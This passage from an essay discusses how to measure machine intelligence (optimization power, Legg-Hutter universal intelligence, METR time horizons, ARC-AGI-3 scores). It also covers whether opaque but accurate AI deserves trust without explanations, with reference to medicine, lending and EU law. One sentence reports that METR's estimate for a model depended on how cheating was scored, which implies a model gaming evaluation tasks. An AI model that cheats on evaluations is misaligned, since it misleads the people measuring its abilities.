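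A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Toby made a more serious objection by comparing two tasks. In one, a machine must output ten million bits in which every bit matches its neighbours. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the ten million bits must form a sound file of a pleasant song. If two million songs qualify, success scores about 9,999,979 bits. The song scores lower, even though composing a good song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

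Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people see at once that a short program solves it. If a machine had to guess whole sequences and learned only whether each guess was right, the first task would be harder because it has fewer solutions. (He described the task as producing alternating bits, but that also has two solutions.) He concluded that impressiveness is a more complicated quantity that someone would have to construct from optimization power.

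The reply defends the arithmetic but concedes that the score doesn't measure how hard the task is for a solver that can use the problem's structure. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), where Toby repeated the objection, another commenter noted that the identical bits would still be much easier than the song if the machine received a graded score for each attempt instead of only right or wrong. Real solvers usually get some feedback of this kind.

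Another objection concerned a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. With the money he can achieve far more than Einstein could, so he has more optimization power, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky doesn't answer this example directly, but elsewhere in the thread he tells the economist Robin Hanson that he doesn't equate intelligence with raw power in a single domain. He defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, and the password wouldn't help the man prove a theorem.

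Yudkowsky had suggested measuring efficiency by dividing power by the resources used. Hanson said this made little sense, and Yudkowsky accepted that it was naive. A mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps has the same ratio as one that gets 80 bits from two trillion, but the second is probably much better designed. It is also unclear how many resources a password represents. Yudkowsky allowed that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds cannot be ranked.

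The score can also be low for a very capable system. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a coin not come up heads on its next flip. Even if the AI vaporises the coin and builds machinery around a star to make sure, it can't score more than about one bit, because a random flip would meet the goal half the time.

Yudkowsky himself writes that nobody can calculate optimization power for a real-world problem. In practice, the concept is useful as a reminder to ask how often a random choice would have done equally well. For example, if a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, anyone can compare its choices with 600 names drawn at random.

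### An average over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, also wanted an absolute measure. An IQ score compares a person with a larger group. They point out that such a comparison would work badly for machines, because some may be many orders of magnitude better than others and the group changes with every advance in technology. They aimed to measure what they took to be common to many definitions of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

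An environment here is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards and responds to what it does, such as a maze or a game. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't always explain a goal to a machine, any more than to a rat. The agent's score is

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V,

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer program could produce. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent that can handle only the simplest will still lose points.

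K can't be computed in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing which shorter programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will run forever.

The length of a program also depends on the language, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose only two environments mattered, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.6 in the maze and 1.0 in the card game. One reference machine needs 3 bits to describe the maze and 5 to describe the card game, and another needs 5 bits for the maze and 3 for the card game.

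| Program lengths (maze, card game) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits, 5 bits | 0.119 | 0.106 |
| 5 bits, 3 bits | 0.053 | 0.144 |

The same agents are now ranked in a different order. Switching machines changes a program's length by at most a fixed amount, so the choice of machine matters less for very long programs. But the shortest programs carry most of the weight, and for them a few bits make a large difference. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that a suitable choice of machine can bring an agent's score close to the highest or the lowest possible, so they called the measure entirely subjective.

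Anyone who wants an actual number must choose a finite set of environments and decide how to weight them, which amounts to writing a benchmark.

### Tasks measured in human hours

To find a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. A simple version is

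chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s),

where s describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A horizon of four hours therefore doesn't mean that anyone can hand over four hours of work and rely on getting it back finished. For 80% reliability, this model's limit is one hour.

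The curve has the same shape as Elo's, with tasks in place of opponents. But a task's rating comes from the time people needed to complete it, so the result has meaning outside the pool of models. Someone can understand what a four-hour task is without having heard of the other models.

The time a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand could take hours, but any computer does it instantly. Legg and Hutter note that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that people once regarded as hallmarks of intelligence but that are trivial for machines. The time also depends on who does the work, because a programmer who knows a project well may fix a fault much faster than a newcomer.

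The scale becomes unreliable at lengths for which it has few tasks. In 2026, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Five tasks reveal little about which of two models is more capable. Suppose each task takes a person 20 hours, and two models, with horizons of 16 and 64 hours, attempt each task once. With s equal to 1, the weaker model has a 44% chance of solving each task and the stronger one 76%. The weaker model will still solve at least as many tasks as the stronger one about 22% of the time. Repeating the attempts would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but the comparison would still rest on the same five tasks, one of which might happen to suit one of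 the models.

When a test has few long tasks, a few uncertain results can move the estimate a long way. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how METR scored cheating. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive because a skilled person has to spend days or weeks on each one to establish its length. Tasks that no person can complete can't be placed on this scale, because a task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it.

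### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, uses people as a reference point in a different way. It consists of interactive puzzles without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. On 3 September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, produced the 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps available from earlier steps.

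ARC Prize uses Astra's Standard score of 62.7% to compare it with other models, because none of them gets special equipment. The 99.9% score may be more relevant to a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's features. Much of the difficulty in the Standard test came from how the harness handled earlier steps, so someone who saw only that score might have wrongly concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond the model. Because a low score can always have a cause like this, the higher of two honestly earned scores is the better guide to what a system can do.

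Astra scored 99.9%, so the test has almost no room left to show improvement. A later model with the same equipment would score about 100% whether it was slightly or enormously better than Astra. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize has said it is not claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, and a full score on puzzles that people can solve would not show that it had.

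### Past the end of every scale

Suppose a chess program wins all 100 of its games against opponents rated 2,800. By the same reasoning as for driverless cars without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that it would win more than 97% of such games. That puts its rating at least 600 points above its opponents', for a minimum of about 3,400. A thousand straight wins would raise the minimum to about 3,800. Neither record sets a maximum, because a program rated 40,000 would also win every game.

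A judge can rank two game-playing programs by having them play each other, even if no person can follow the games. If neither wins every game, the results also give the gap between them in rating points. With three or more programs, the judge should have every pair play, in case the results form a cycle. Without a contest, one system still ranks above another if it solves every problem the other solves, plus some the other doesn't, using no more time or computing power. If each solves problems that the other can't, someone must decide which problems matter more before the two can be ranked.

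The judge's own forecasts can also provide evidence. *Optimization* notes that a judge who rates a smarter mind's plans by their expected results will underestimate that mind, because it may have better estimates of what the plans will achieve. If so, the results will be consistently better than the judge expected. Suppose a logistics manager reviews each of a program's plans and expects an average saving of €100, but the actual savings average €130 over hundreds of plans. This is good evidence that the program takes account of something she misses, but she can't tell from it how much better the savings could have been.

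All of these methods require the judge to recognise success. A program that advises a government on policy for the next fifty years may have no opponent, no test with known answers and no results that anyone now alive will be able to assess. In that case we can't rank its skill at the task or put a lower bound on it. The visitor on the way to the airport could predict that he would arrive because he knew where his friend was going. If he hadn't known, he could have watched every turn without learning whether she was driving well or lost.

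## Whether a good record is enough without reasons

Suppose the prostate program has passed every test a judge could reasonably ask for, in trials that were large enough and measured results that matter to patients. The program marks a new patient positive, and he asks why he should take hormones. His doctor can say only that men with positive results have, on average, done better with hormones. Philosophers disagree about whether that answer is enough.

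### Beliefs from a reliable process

The case for relying on the record usually starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Most people who trust their eyesight can't explain how the retina works, but according to reliabilism they can still be justified in believing what they see.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who set out the theory in 1979, illustrated it with an espresso machine. Suppose a good machine makes a good cup 95% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. After one good cup, the next is more likely to be good if the machine is a good one, so it matters which machine made the cup, although one cup hardly shows which it was.

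In its simplest form, reliabilism doesn't require the believer to have evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations and add that requirement. Researchers may believe a simulation's results without following every step, but they need reasons to think that the simulation is reliable. They can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can also use robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes to the model's structure. The simulation's past successes and failures also count, as does expert judgment, though Durán and Formanek consider it weak on its own. Each of these methods needs support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of support ends.

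Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medicine. They argue that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation. They don't think a second program built to explain the first would solve the problem, because its explanation would need checking too.

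Durán and Jongsma also argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. One of their examples is a program that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Suppose the program reliably puts the risk at 20%. If doctors treat all such babies, four will get antibiotics needlessly for each one who needs them. That is worthwhile only if treating one infection late is worse than giving four needless treatments, and doctors can't judge that from the program's accuracy.

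### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have long relied on treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

London accepts that some experts should be able to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because engineers understand the relevant causes well. Medical theories are much less complete, and a plausible one can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin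 A. The researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

London concludes that testing a treatment matters more than explaining it, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate programs is a "lethal prejudice". He discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The researchers therefore chose a less accurate model they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the danger was in using it to decide who needed care. He wants regulators to limit each program to the tasks it has passed tests for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

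The example also gives some support to the other side, because people who can read a model may notice such a problem before it harms anyone. The comparison with drugs is limited too, because a successful drug trial shows that giving the drug helps, while a record of accurate predictions doesn't show that acting on them helps. London therefore asks for trials that measure what happens to patients when doctors use the program, as the Swedish mammography trial did. His argument supports relying on programs that have passed such trials, and far fewer programs have done so than have good accuracy figures.

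In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge of lethal prejudice by pointing out that doctors may prefer systems they can interpret. Suppose doctors alone are right 75% of the time, an opaque program 90% and an interpretable one 85%. If doctors follow the opaque program in half of cases and otherwise rely on their own judgment, they will be right 82.5% of the time. If they follow the interpretable one in 95% of cases, they will be right 84.5% of the time, so the less accurate program helps more patients. But this argument depends on what doctors actually do, and a hospital could also respond by showing them the opaque program's record. Experiments give little reason to assume that explanations will help doctors tell the program's good advice from its bad.

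### Choosing an expert without being one

People also rely on human experts whose reasoning they can't follow. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records. Some of this evidence is much less useful when the expert is a machine.

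A novice usually can't check two experts' premises but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, but he warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice in debating. This warning matters even more for language models, which can write fluently whether or not they are right.

Agreement between experts is good evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert says yes 80% of the time when the answer is yes and 20% of the time when it is no. Her yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 4. An equally good expert who agrees after working independently multiplies them by 4 again, for a total of 16. A follower who repeats everything she says adds nothing, so the total stays at 4. It also stays at 4 if he repeats her only 90% of the time, whether she is right or wrong. If he repeats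 her yes 90% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, the total is 4 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 6.

Ten copies of one language model are far from equivalent to ten experts, because the copies share many of their errors. Models from different companies are better, but they also share many errors.

Credentials carry over to machines to some extent. A regulator's authorisation can serve the same purpose as a medical licence, if the regulator's tests were sound. But a medical examination tests only a sample of what doctors need to know. We expect a person who passes to have many related abilities, which a program that passes the same examination may lack.

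Bias also matters. Goldman cites an analysis of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company selling a program has money at stake, even though the program itself has no self-interest, so a hospital should find out who ran the tests and who paid for them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an expert's answers at first, but sometimes can later. Most people in 2000 couldn't have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If someone's claims about such things keep turning out to be true, a novice can infer that this person has special knowledge.

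This method suits machines particularly well because a judge can run an unchanged copy of a program on thousands of old cases, more than any human expert would have time for. But a machine's arguments and credentials are weaker evidence than a person's, so the judge has less other evidence to rely on if the record is misleading.

### When the record is about other people

A record describes a class of cases, and every patient belongs to many classes. Suppose the prostate program estimates ten-year risk and has been correct for 1,800 of 2,000 men, or 90%. It was correct for 30 of the 40 men over 80, or 75%, and for 380 of the 400 whose biopsies went through an older scanner, or 95%. The new patient is 84, and his hospital uses the older scanner. Only three men in the record fit both descriptions, and the program was correct for all three.

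The narrowest class resembles him most, but three cases are almost no evidence. A program that was right only 37% of the time would get three out of three about one time in 20. The figure for men over 80 is more useful, though with 40 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 86%. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether age or the scanner matters more. A doctor who knew how the program worked might be able to tell, for instance if it relied on a tissue feature that changes with age.

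Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability depends on the setting. They note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A defender of records could reply that the hospital can improve the record with more cases like this patient's, or check whether his scan resembles those in the tests and leave the decision to the doctor if it doesn't. These steps help with differences someone has thought to look for, but not with an unusual feature that nobody recorded, which human experts can miss too.

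Paul Humphreys raised a related objection about rare but very serious errors. A face recognition program might nearly always identify the right suspect and then make one absurd identification that no careful person would make. The success rate would barely change, but people might reasonably stop trusting the program. This is a good objection to relying on a single percentage. Someone judging the program can partly answer it by recording how serious each error was as well as how often errors occurred, but may need a very long record to learn how often the worst ones happen.

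### Reasons for the person affected

A lender's program might be right about 95% of applicants and wrong about one woman because her file contains another person's default. The program's overall accuracy doesn't help her. If she doesn't know that the default counted against her, she may never find the mistake.

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for what she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes presenting their interests and values to decision-makers and adjusting their conduct to the rules. She considers it especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't freely leave. In her view, people need to know which rule the institution applied, what justifies that rule, and what caused the decision in their own case. She argues that the burden of providing these explanations is tolerable.

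Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that explanations are sometimes valuable but that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The woman whose file wrongly lists a default might do just as well without an explanation if she could read the file and require the lender to correct it. That would be enough if the file had ten entries, but with 500 she would also need to know which ones had lowered her score.

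Explanations are less dependable as a guide to what people should do. London mentions a hospital program that linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's records with a higher chance of readmission, which doesn't mean that patients should take cocaine to stay out of hospital. A borrower who learns what raises her credit score may likewise use that information to get a loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. Fairness may require that she has this chance, but the lender's predictions may become less accurate.

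Patients also need information to choose a treatment. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, think that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have an initial obligation to follow them, but worry that opaque systems will make it harder for doctor and patient to decide together. Durán and Jongsma reply that the real threat is a system that offers only one treatment. A doctor can explain the options, with their risks and side effects, without being able to explain the algorithm.

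These arguments do not refute reliabilism as an account of justified belief. The lender may be justified, given its program's record, in believing that the woman is a poor risk, and still owe her the means to show that this belief is wrong.

### Grounds that accuracy can't excuse

For some decisions, even a correct result is not enough. Suppose 1,000 people watched a football match but only 10 bought tickets. A court that fined every spectator for not paying would be right 99% of the time. Most people would still object to fining a spectator on that evidence alone, because none of it concerns what he did.

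*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) quotes the philosopher Scott Robbins, who argues that opaque programs should not make decisions such as whether to grant a loan, because we must ensure that these decisions don't rest on "inappropriate considerations". A lender could not defend using race, for example, by showing that it improved the predictions.

Ross notes that even if race is left out of the data, a program could combine details such as someone's postcode and university in a way that amounts to judging by race. If the lender tested the program by changing the race on an application, the result would stay the same, because the program never used that entry.

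The best reply is that a judge can often detect improper grounds without seeing the program's reasoning. The lender could compare applicants of different races who have similar incomes and repayment histories. If the program approved 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the lender would have to explain the difference or stop using the program. Such comparisons can reveal discrimination that no individual applicant could prove. But they cover only the grounds that someone thought to test. They also cannot show that a decision rested on evidence about the particular person when it had to, as in the football case.

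Ross believes that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, and that other signs can sometimes replace it. People without scientific training reasonably rely on experts to tell them what level of carbon monoxide is dangerous. This comparison is helpful but leaves out an important safeguard. A patient may be unable to follow a cardiologist's reasoning, but another cardiologist can follow it and object. There may be no one who can do that for a large neural network.

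### Whether people are any less opaque

In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues argued that demands for transparency often hold machines to a higher standard than people. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes their claim that the processes behind human choices are "far from transparent", particularly when people rely on intuition, and that people often invent reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that if we accept such explanations from people, we should accept similar ones from machines.

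An experiment by Johansson and colleagues supports the first part of this argument. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. But choosing between faces is a trivial task, and the result doesn't show that a judge who writes a long ruling is equally mistaken about its basis.

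According to Ross, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) accept that there is a double standard but defend it. One possible justification is that machines operate on a larger scale. A prejudiced loan officer might handle 1,000 applications a year, and colleagues with different faults would handle others. If every bank used the same program, a single hidden fault could affect millions of applicants, who would have nowhere else to go. But a program's owner can test for a fault on thousands of cases and correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with loan officers.

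Peters defends people differently, arguing that when they give reasons, they often commit themselves to acting on them later. Suppose a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. Even if that was not the real cause, she may now feel bound to reject the next inexperienced applicant, and her colleagues can complain if she doesn't. Giving the reason makes it a better guide to her decisions. Peters argues that the systems that explain AI decisions have no such effect on those decisions. Peters claims only that this difference sometimes makes people more transparent than AI systems.

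Peters mainly discussed programs in which one system makes the decision and another explains it. Today's language models are less clear-cut, because the reasons a model has already written can influence what it writes next. That influence usually ends with the conversation unless someone stores the reasons and gives them back to the model. A judge could measure the influence by asking a model to state a rule and checking whether its later decisions follow that rule.

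The charge of a double standard is strongest when people reject an accurate program in favour of a less accurate person whose reasons are no easier to verify. It is weaker when the human decision comes with safeguards the program lacks, such as an appeal to a higher court. The standards then differ because the institutions around the decisions differ, and people can ask a lender or court that wants to use a program to provide equivalent safeguards.

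### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice largely settled the question in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the case about the customer who was refused a phone contract because of her credit rating. It held that the regulation gives people this right.

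The Court linked this right to contestability, because people need the information to give their own view and challenge the decision. It suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling someone how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed one payment instead of three. The lender could find this out by running the program again with altered data, even if nobody understood how the program worked.

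This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions by people who use the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

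Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, and to 2 August 2028 for the others. Article 86 is separate from those duties, so its date may not have moved. But it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so people may be unable to rely on it in practice until December 2027.

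A European patient with prostate cancer would probably not benefit from either rule. His doctor makes the final decision, and Article 86 doesn't cover most medical devices. Ordinary medical consent rules would require the doctor to explain the benefits and risks of the hormones and the alternatives to them, but probably not which features of his biopsy led the program to mark him positive.
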